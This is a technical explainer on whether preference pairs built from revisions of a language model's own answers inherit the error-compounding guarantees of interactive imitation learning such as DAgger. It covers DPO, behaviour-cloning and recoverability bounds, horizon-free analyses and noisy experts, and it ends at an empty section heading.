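# Preference Data from Corrections of a Model's Own Outputs: Do the Guarantees of Interactive Imitation Learning Carry Over?

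## What is a correction pair, and why compare it with interactive imitation?

After general training on large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through post-training, which makes it better at following instructions, reasoning and avoiding harmful answers. Much of post-training uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair treated as better. Training shifts the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one.

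One way to get the two answers is to let the model in training (the student) write one, then ask a more capable person or model (the reviser) to correct it. The student's original answer becomes the rejected item and the correction becomes the chosen item. Together they form a correction pair.

Interactive imitation learning, an older procedure from robotics, looks much like collecting correction pairs. The robot acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the robot retrains on that advice. This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee that mistakes do not compound over a long task. Checking whether correction pairs come with the same guarantee requires defining some terms first.

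### Policies, states and horizons

A policy is a rule that assigns, in each situation, a probability to every available action. A robot controller is a policy, and so is a language model, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

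$$\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) = \pi_\theta(y_1\,|\,x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2\,|\,x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T\,|\,x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_1$ to $y_T$ its tokens in order, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The state is what the policy conditions on when it acts. For a language model, the state is the prompt and all the text so far, and the action is the next token, so each token the model writes becomes part of its next state.

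The horizon, written $T$ or $H$, is the number of decisions in one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish. It depends on what counts as a decision. If each token is a decision, a page of text has a horizon of several hundred. If the entire answer is a single action, the horizon is one, and there are no later decisions for a mistake to affect. For agents, which work through a task by calling tools and reading the results, the unit can be something in between. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, treat one turn (some reasoning plus a tool call) as the action and the whole history of prompt, turns and tool outputs as the state. The choice of unit matters because the guarantee concerns how errors grow with $T$.

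Data are on-policy if the current student produced them and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as a human writer, another model, or an earlier version of the student. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether learning is online, with new data arriving during training, or offline, with a fixed dataset. The two distinctions interact, because a fixed set of answers sampled from the student is on-policy when training begins but drifts off-policy with every update.

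### One prompt, four pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compare four ways of making a preference pair. One of their examples is simple enough to follow through all four. A user pastes in a table of five restaurants, three in Paris, one in New York and one in London, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is as an example for this context. The student is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It rates the example highly relevant, but its reasoning gives Paris 2 of the 5 restaurants in one line and 3 in the next.

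Under the *on-policy judge* method, the student answers the prompt twice and a judge, often another language model, picks the better answer. The pair therefore contains only things the student already writes, and it may not include an answer with the right count.

Under the *off-policy judge* method, two other models answer and the judge picks the better answer, so this student's miscount never enters the data. D'Oosterlinck's team took these pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which models weaker than this student wrote about 80% of the winning answers.

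The *stronger preferred* method needs no judge. GPT-4-turbo answers the prompt from scratch, and its answer is automatically preferred to the student's. The miscount is now in the data as part of the rejected answer. But the new answer may also differ in length, layout and line of argument, and nothing in the pair identifies the count as the difference that mattered.

For a correction pair, GPT-4-turbo receives the prompt, the student's answer, and instructions to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision keeps the outline and changes the 2 to a 3.

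The team built all four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used token overlap and edit distance to measure how similar the two answers in each pair are. Token overlap is the share of tokens in either answer that appear in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Method | Rejected item | Chosen item | Token overlap (%) | Edit distance |
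| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy judge | Worse of two student answers | Better of two student answers | 39.06 | 1258 |
| Off-policy judge | Worse of two answers by other models | Better of two answers by other models | 18.05 | 1203 |
| Stronger preferred | Student's answer | Stronger model's fresh answer | 24.35 | 1607 |
| Correction pair | Student's answer | Reviser's version of that answer | 43.11 | 1108 |

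D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that revision gives the closest pairs by a wide margin. The margin is wide compared with using a fresh answer, but less so compared with using two samples from the same student (43 against 39). And 1,100 characters is a lot of editing for a minimal revision. Some of it may be changes like those in the restaurant example, where GPT-4-turbo fixed the count but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and dropped the student's closing question. The argument for small revisions is that fewer differences within a pair leave less doubt about which difference matters. In the paper's experiments, the revised pairs did produce the largest improvement on the main benchmark, though not with the standard loss.

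*Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant in which the correction is about a sentence long. The student writes a full solution to a mathematics or programming problem. If the result is wrong, the method looks for sentences in which the student's next-token probabilities were most spread out. A stronger model rewrites such a sentence, given the same preceding text, and continues to a solution. If that solution passes a correctness check, the rewritten sentence becomes the chosen item and the student's sentence the rejected one. In one example, a coin puzzle, the student starts with the largest coin and overshoots, while the rewritten sentence uses two equal coins.

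### The DPO loss

A pair does nothing until some loss function turns it into an update of the weights. The usual choice is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\text{DPO loss} = -\,\underset{\text{pairs in } \mathcal{D}}{\text{average}}\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

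- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loser").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the student in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before this stage.
- $\Delta(y)$ compares how probable an answer is now with how probable it was at the start. This logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely.
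- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the scale. In the derivation it is the price of moving away from the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result can serve as a probability.

The formula follows from two assumptions. One is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their hidden rewards. The other is that the ideal model maximises reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. Under the second assumption, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term, so the student can train on pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

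At the start of training, the student equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the bracket becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so it would fall to the same value if the log-probability of the chosen answer dropped by 5 and that of the rejected answer dropped by 15. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the student's implied rewards still rank in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

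The formula does not specify where the answers come from. In the original method, both answers come from the reference model, people choose the one they prefer, and the student trains on the resulting fixed dataset. In a correction pair, the chosen answer may be one the student was very unlikely to write, and it can be labeled as preferred because it is the revision, without anyone comparing the two answers.

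### Early mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a student policy to reproduce an expert's behaviour. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, records the expert at work and uses supervised learning to train the student to output the expert's action in each recorded state. The student therefore trains only on states that the expert's behaviour led to, which is a weakness because its own behaviour determines the states it encounters once it acts alone.

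An early self-driving project ran into this problem. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van from camera images, using a human driver's steering as the target. The human kept to the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of steering back after straying to one side. A slight error would put the van in a position the network hadn't been trained on, where another error was more likely, and the errors could compound. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image into 14 extra views and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. He could do this because of the road's geometry, but most tasks have no similar way to calculate the right correction.

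The problem gets worse when a policy's input includes its own past actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from human data that braking nearly always follows braking, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A language model is always in roughly this position, because its input includes the text it has already written.

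Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, print a transcript in which something like this happened to a coding agent. The task was to repair yamllint, a program that checks configuration files and that was ignoring a user's list of files to skip. The student, a 32-billion-parameter model, spent 29 turns rereading the same few source files in 50-line chunks without finding the bug. By then its state was a long record of fruitless rereading, which a competent expert's demonstrations would seldom contain. The researchers then switched to a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which read two more chunks, found that the code accepted a single string but not a list, and wrote a working patch. Across a sample of ten such tasks, the distance between the students' histories and the expert's narrowed slightly until about turn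 10 and then kept growing, even though those students had trained on the expert's own runs.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, formalised this problem, called compounding error, with a bound on total error under behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger trains a first policy on expert demonstrations and runs it. The expert then provides the right action for every state the policy visited. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole collection, and repeats the process. In some versions, the expert also takes some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor early policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better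 one would never visit.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With behaviour cloning, training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Under certain conditions, DAgger's error bound grows linearly with the horizon (the number of steps in the task), rather than with its square as in behaviour cloning.

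### The analogy and its four conditions

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job in DAgger as saying whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the right action was. A reviser does nearly the same job on text the student wrote, supplying what the student should have written.

The analogy should be checked before it is accepted. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on assumptions about the learning algorithm and how well the student can fit the labels, and that collecting corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. Lauffer and colleagues let the expert take over partway through the student's run, then train the student on the expert's actions. This is much closer to DAgger than rewriting a finished answer, but they say their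 method is not known to share DAgger's guarantee.

Li and colleagues classify training methods by whose states they use, who supplies the labels and how much weight each example gets. Their scheme doesn't include preference losses, but with small changes it gives four conditions for comparing a correction pair with DAgger.

1. *Whose states are labelled.* DAgger collects labels in states that the student reaches. A correction pair also starts from the student's text, but after the first word the reviser changes, the rest of the revision follows a text that the student did not write.
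2. *What the label is.* DAgger's expert gives its own action for one particular state. A reviser typically reads the whole attempt, including everything after the mistake, and returns a whole new version.
3. *Which loss the student minimises.* DAgger uses a supervised loss that measures disagreement with the expert. DPO acts on the gap between two answers, relative to a reference model.
4. *Whether the loop repeats.* DAgger goes back to each new student for fresh states and keeps the old labels. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues collected their corrections once, from the student as it was before training, and then made 18 passes over them.

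## What exactly does interactive imitation guarantee?

The guarantee rests on two upper bounds on how much worse than the expert a student can do. Ross and Bagnell's bound for behaviour cloning grows quadratically with the number of steps in the task. The bound that Ross and colleagues use for DAgger grows linearly, but only if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little additional loss.

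The student is $\pi$ and the expert is $\pi^*$, and we assume the expert has one right action in each state. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when $\pi$ acts alone for $T$ steps. The cost can measure whatever matters for the task, such as falls from a track, and the student does not need to observe it. Both bounds limit the student's excess cost, $J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$.

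Both theorems use $\varepsilon$ for the chance that the student picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the $T$ steps, but they measure it on different states, so the two values are not the same quantity. For behaviour cloning, $\varepsilon$ is the error on the states the expert visits, while for DAgger it is the error on the states the student visits, which is harder to make small.

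### Behaviour cloning can cost T²ε

If the student's error on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a short informal argument. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of a mistake at step $t$, and assume the worst case, in which a student who makes a mistake cannot recover for the rest of the episode. A mistake at step 1 then adds at most $T$ to the excess, a mistake at step 2 adds at most $T-1$, and so on, so the expected excess is at most $T\varepsilon_1 + (T-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$. Each multiplier is at most $T$, and the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the sum is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Since the excess can never be larger than $T$, the bound is only informative while $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$.

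In some tasks, the loss really is this large. *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which only the first decision matters: the right action leads to a state that gives a reward forever, and the wrong one leads to a dead end. The slides use discounted rewards, but a version with 50 steps works the same way. A student that gets the first step wrong half the time and every other step right has an average error of $0.5/50 = 0.01$ on the expert's states, so it looks 99% accurate. But it loses the reward from all 50 steps in half of its episodes, so its expected loss is 25, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

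Usually the errors are more spread out. Suppose instead that the student has a 0.01 chance of a mistake at every step, and that the first mistake is irreversible, so that this step and every later one cost 1. The chance that the student has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 50 - 99\left(1-0.99^{50}\right) \approx 10.9$$

About 40% of episodes go wrong, and those lose nearly 28 steps on average. If the next step undoes each mistake, a mistake loses one step, and the expected total is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ steps. The student is equally accurate in both cases, but the expected number of lost steps is 22 times higher in the first.

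There are cases in between. Ross and colleagues cite one from Kääriäinen, in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item. His formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a process in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to cancel it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ throughout, the expected costs are:

| Horizon $T$ | Bound: $T^2\varepsilon$, or $T$ if smaller | First mistake irreversible | Mistake lasts until another cancels it | Next step undoes the mistake |
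| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 28.7 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 114.3 | 75.9 | 2 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles the cost in the last column, while the cost when mistakes are irreversible rises by a factor of 3.4. But the last column assumes that the student can undo its mistakes, which behaviour cloning does not teach.

*Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2025) points out that the quadratic bound is for discrete actions, so it covers language models, which choose among a finite set of tokens. The bound is also a worst case, and later results show that cloning with a suitable loss can do much better.

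### Recoverability and the bound uTε

How much a mistake costs depends on what happens afterwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode if the action in state $s$ is $a$ and the expert acts from then on. The recoverability $u$ is a number such that

$$Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the student can reach at step $t$. In words, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small $u$ means that mistakes are easy to recover from. In the 50-step example, $u$ is 50 when the first mistake is irreversible and 1 when the next step can undo it.

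If the student's error on *its own* states is $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted rewards. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version for a fixed horizon as an exercise. In terms of costs, it is

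$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \underset{s_t \text{ reached by } \pi}{\text{average}} \big[\,Q_t(s_t,\pi) - Q_t(s_t,\pi^*)\,\big]$$

where $Q_t(s_t,\pi)$ means that the student chooses the action at step $t$ and the expert chooses all the later ones.

The proof uses episodes in which the student acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. The expected cost is $J(\pi^*)$ when $k=0$ and $J(\pi)$ when $k=T$. Raising $k$ from $t-1$ to $t$ changes only who acts at step $t$. The student still chooses every action before step $t$, so the distribution of states at that step stays the same, and the expert still acts after it. The expected cost therefore changes by the $t$-th term of the sum, and adding up all $T$ changes gives $J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)$.

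The difference in the brackets is zero when the student and the expert agree on an action, and at most $u$ when they disagree. The chances of disagreement at the $T$ steps add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the whole sum is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $T=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.5 if $u=1$ and 2.5 if $u=5$. If $u=50$, it is 25, which is no better than the bound for behaviour cloning.

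The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can also swap the student and the expert. The sum then runs over the expert's states, and the student finishes the episode after each disagreement. A student in unfamiliar states might incur a cost of 1 at every remaining step, so each disagreement can add as much as $T$ to the total, which is therefore at most $T \times T\varepsilon$, the behaviour cloning bound again. Unlike low error on the expert's states, low error on the student's own states also constrains what the student does after a mistake, because the states that follow a mistake are among them.

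Ross and colleagues describe two situations in which $u$ is small. In the first, the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. Their kart-racing game made recovery easier by putting a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. In the second, the cost counts disagreements with the expert, so $u$ is at most 1.

The DAgger paper's handwriting test is of the second kind. The student reads a word one letter at a time and uses its guess for the previous letter as part of the input for the next. A wrong guess doesn't change what the next letter is, so the student can still get that one right. A student trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6% of letters right, against 82% for one that ignored the previous letter. DAgger reached 85.5%. This is the closest of the paper's three tests to a language model writing text, and the gain from interaction was modest. However, only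 a small part of the student's input came from its own guesses, whereas a language model's input can consist mostly of its own text.

### Why repeated rounds produce a good student

The bound $uT\varepsilon$ is useful only if we can train a student to have low error on the states it visits, which shift every time the student changes.

Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 trains on starting states. The student then runs that policy for one step, the expert labels the resulting states, and the policy for step 2 trains on those labels. The same process repeats for each later step. Each policy trains on the kind of states it will later face, which stops errors from compounding. But a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

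DAgger trains a single policy, and the proof that this works comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions in which the learner only finds out the loss after committing to a choice. In round $i$, the student commits to a policy $\pi_i$. Running $\pi_i$ determines the states, and the expert labels them. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of any policy $\pi$ on those states, where the loss measures disagreement with the expert. After $N$ rounds, the average regret is

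$$\gamma_N = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)}_{\text{each policy on its own states}} - \;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N:\ \text{best single policy on all the states}}$$

A learning method is *no-regret* if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the rounds continue, whatever the sequence of losses. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret under suitable conditions. By round 100, a new batch makes up 1% of the dataset, so adding it barely changes the policy. The policy trained before the batch was added therefore does almost as well on that batch as the policy trained after. This argument depends on the loss being strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with enough curvature that a small change in the data moves the minimum only slightly. For such losses, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

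The first term in the regret is the average, over all the policies trained so far, of each policy's loss *on its own states*. Rearranging the formula shows that this average equals $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one policy must be no worse than the average, so its loss on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Suppose a single policy could fit all the collected labels with a loss of 0.01, and the regret has fallen to 0.002. Then one of the trained policies has a loss of at most 0.012 on its own states. If $T=50$ and $u=1$, its cost is at most 0.6 higher than the expert's.

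In general, Ross and colleagues show that after about $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

That count assumes unlimited runs of the student in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. In practice, DAgger can need far fewer. A lap of the kart track was about 1,000 decisions, so the formula gives about a million rounds even with $u=1$, but the kart stopped falling off the track after 15. This may be partly because $T$ is too pessimistic. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading it as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of a single mistake can last.

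Bagnell also puts the result this way: either the labels become too hard for any policy in the class to fit, or one of the rounds, not necessarily the last, produces a good policy. Using the theorem as stated requires testing the policies and keeping the best, or picking one at random for each episode. Bagnell says that taking the last one is usually good enough.

### What the theorem needs

**Labels on the student's states.** If the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds, its share has to fade out. An expert that acts with probability 0.01 at each step acts at least once in 39% of 50-step episodes, and its action influences the states that follow. A test on the game Super Mario Bros., in which the student often got stuck against obstacles, compared different rates of fading. Halving the expert's share each round gave a slightly better result than removing the expert after the first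 round (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round.

The guarantee depends on an expert who can act well from the states the student reaches, because $u$ is defined with the expert taking over from those states. An expert that performs very well on its own path but badly elsewhere can therefore have a large $u$. The bound is also relative to the expert, so it allows the student to be as bad as the expert.

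The proof requires **a training loss at least as large as the chance of disagreement**, so that a low loss implies few disagreements. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has this property: if the student assigns probability $p$ to the expert's action, the loss is $-\log p$, which is never less than $1-p$, the chance of disagreement. But the loss treats all disagreements alike, regardless of how much harm they do. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) therefore introduces AggreVaTe, a variant that takes this harm into account.

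The theorem doesn't assume that the policy class can fit the expert's labels perfectly, an assumption Bagnell considers far too strict. Any error the class can't avoid goes into $\varepsilon_N$. If the best policy in the class still disagrees with the expert 10% of the time, the bound for $T=50$ and $u=1$ is an excess of 5 plus the constant, and more rounds will not lower it. This happens when the expert knows something the student cannot see. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. Its controller had no memory, so it would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of mismatch and argues that it makes interaction with the environment necessary, since the student is bound to make some mistakes.

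The guarantee requires repeated rounds with a no-regret learner. After a single round of labels, the retrained student may have a low error on the old student's states, but it will visit somewhat different states, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee about those until the regret is small. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for models with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel machines. A large neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so for language models even textbook DAgger lacks this part of the proof. Bagnell reports that the approach is often remarkably effective anyway.

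Whether $u$ is small depends on the task and the expert, and more training does not change it. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode even when the expert takes over afterward, $u$ is close to $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

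## Does interaction still help when the student is a language model?

So far, DAgger's advantage has been that its bound grows linearly with the horizon, while behaviour cloning's grows quadratically. But the quadratic bound comes from one particular analysis of behaviour cloning, and a better analysis removes much of the gap. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behaviour cloning with log loss (another name for cross-entropy) can have a guarantee that does not explicitly depend on the horizon. Where that guarantee applies, labelling the student's own states needs a justification other than the quadratic bound.

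### Counting spoiled episodes instead of wrong steps

Suppose the student trains on $n$ expert demonstrations, each a full episode of $H$ steps, and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the student could end up with. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$ (the realizability assumption), then with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

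where $\hat\pi$ is the trained student, $J$ is now expected total *reward*, so higher is better, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The left-hand side is the student's regret.

The older argument first bounds the student's average error per step, on the expert's states, by about $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies that bound by $RH$. When every step earns a reward of up to 1, $RH$ equals the $T^2$ factor in the earlier bound.

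Foster and colleagues avoid that multiplication by counting episodes instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the share of episodes in which the student disagrees with the expert at least once. The student can't lose more than $R$ in an episode, so the regret is at most $R\rho$. And $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the student is acting, because they take the same actions and pass through the same states until they first disagree. This argument therefore doesn't need the factor of $H$ that the older one used to get from errors on the expert's states to losses on the student's.

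The remaining step is to show that $\rho$ is small, which is easy if every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic. A policy that makes a mistake in a share $\rho$ of episodes matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n \le e^{-\rho n}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the probability that any of them matches all $n$ is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\rho n}$. With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is 5% at $\rho \approx 0.0168$. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then with at least 95% probability the student loses at most 1.7 percentage points, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. Multiplying $\rho$ by $H$ would give a bound of 84 points at 50 steps and an uninformative bound of more than 100 points at 5,000.

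The 50-step student that gets its first step wrong half the time has a $\rho$ of 0.5. A deterministic policy like that would match ten demonstrations only about once in 1,000 tries, so this student is not a counterexample.

With log loss, the argument also covers students that output probabilities and fit the data imperfectly. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so minimising log loss fits the distribution of whole answers. The guarantee still holds if the student falls slightly short of the best possible loss, but it depends on the total shortfall over the answer, which grows with length when the shortfall per token is fixed.

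### Where the horizon can hide

The regret can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$. If every step earns a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the regret is linear in $H$. DAgger's guarantee, $uH\log|\Pi|/n$ in this notation, is better only if the recoverability $u$ is well below 1.

Dependence on $H$ can also return through $|\Pi|$. If the student has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, which makes behaviour cloning quadratic again when every step earns reward. DAgger does provably better in that setting because its bound has $u$ in place of $R$. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so it doesn't get this benefit from interaction. But a longer task may require a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models to close strings of brackets in the right order by imitating another model of the same design,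 and regret rose with the length of the string. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer episodes only continued the same behaviour, regret stayed flat or fell as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. They attribute the difference to the bracket task getting harder with length. The expert network's weights did grow with length, but that is only a rough proxy for difficulty.

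If the expert is random, as a language model is when it samples its answers, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bound still does not depend explicitly on the horizon if the reward is a single mark for the finished answer. Foster and colleagues therefore suspect that the runaway errors seen in language models come from failing to learn the expert's distribution well enough rather than from next-token prediction itself.

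None of this gives usable numbers for a real language model. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $\log|\Pi|$ of about $10^{10}$, so the simple bound would need more than ten billion demonstrations before it guaranteed anything. DAgger's bound contains the same $\log|\Pi|$, so it has the same problem. The theorem is still useful for showing how the error scales with $H$.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this guarantee across all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. To see why, suppose one episode in $n$ starts with a rare kind of prompt, which stays relevant for all $H$ steps, and the student can learn the right response only by seeing the expert respond to it. After $n$ episodes there is a 37% chance that the prompt has never come up, in which case the student has to guess. Interaction doesn't help, because the student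 can't control which prompts it gets.

The exceptions they found depend on the structure of the task. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to predict, but any first move is easy to repair. Behaviour cloning still has to learn the first move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair in a few episodes. In another, the expert never visits a state that would reveal which policy it is following. A student that deliberately visits that state identifies the policy almost immediately, while DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't explore. They call these constructions somewhat contrived, but the first resembles writing, where there are many good ways to open an answer and the student needs only one that it can continue well.

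### An expert that makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the expert's demonstrations show what the student should do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption to explain why *on-policy distillation* often beats training on a stronger model's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the stronger model supplies next-token probabilities at every point in it, which is close to DAgger for text. Its advantage is puzzling because it appears even when both models have the same architecture, so the student should be able to represent the expert.

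Their noisy expert is

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the noisy expert's action comes from the clean expert $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and from a noise distribution $\nu$ otherwise. The student observes only the noisy expert's actions but has to match the clean expert. In the simplest version, the student is given $\eta$ and $\nu$ and can correct for them.

For behaviour cloning with that correction, Sriraman and colleagues prove

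$$D^2(\pi^*, \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of episodes that the two policies produce, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The number $\kappa$ limits how strongly the noise can favour actions that the policies rarely take, and equals 1 for deterministic policies. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $H = 50$, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ is $0.9^{-52} \approx 240$, so this bound requires roughly 240 times as many demonstrations as it would with a clean expert.

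That is an upper bound, but no offline method can do much better in the worst case. Take two possible experts that agree everywhere except at the last of 50 steps, in a task where any noise before then leads to a dead end. Only $0.9^{49}$ of the noisy demonstrations, about 1 in 175, get as far as the step that distinguishes them. Allowing for noise at that step too, the exponent in the lower bound is $H+1$, for a factor of about 216. (A more general lower bound has the same exponent but applies only to very small target errors. With $\kappa = 1$ and 50 steps, the target has to be below about $10^{-17}$.)

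With interaction, the expert only supplies labels, so a wrong label doesn't change the course of the episode. In the two-expert example, a student that has learned the first 49 steps always reaches the last one and gets a correct label there 95% of the time. For deterministic policies, the factor relating error on noisy labels to distance from the clean expert is then about $1/(1-\eta)^2$, which does not depend on the horizon.

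| Noise per step $\eta$ | Offline factor, $H=50$ | Offline factor, $H=500$ | Offline factor, $H=5{,}000$ | Interactive factor, any $H$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 149 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 155 | about $10^{22}$ | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 240 | about $10^{23}$ | about $10^{229}$ | 1.23 |

The effect of noise depends roughly on $\eta H$, the expected number of slips per episode. Noise hardly affects behaviour cloning when this number is below one, but at ten or more, learning from whole demonstrations becomes infeasible in the worst case.

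The general interactive algorithm, NAIL, has a weaker guarantee than the last column suggests. It needs on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2\big)$ episodes to reach a distance of $\varepsilon$. That is polynomial in $H$, but at $\eta = \varepsilon = 0.1$ it is smaller than the offline bound for deterministic policies only when the horizon exceeds about 110 steps, ignoring constants. A variant for deterministic experts has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon and doesn't require knowing the noise, as long as there isn't too much of it and it doesn't concentrate on a few wrong actions.

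### The experiments with noisy experts

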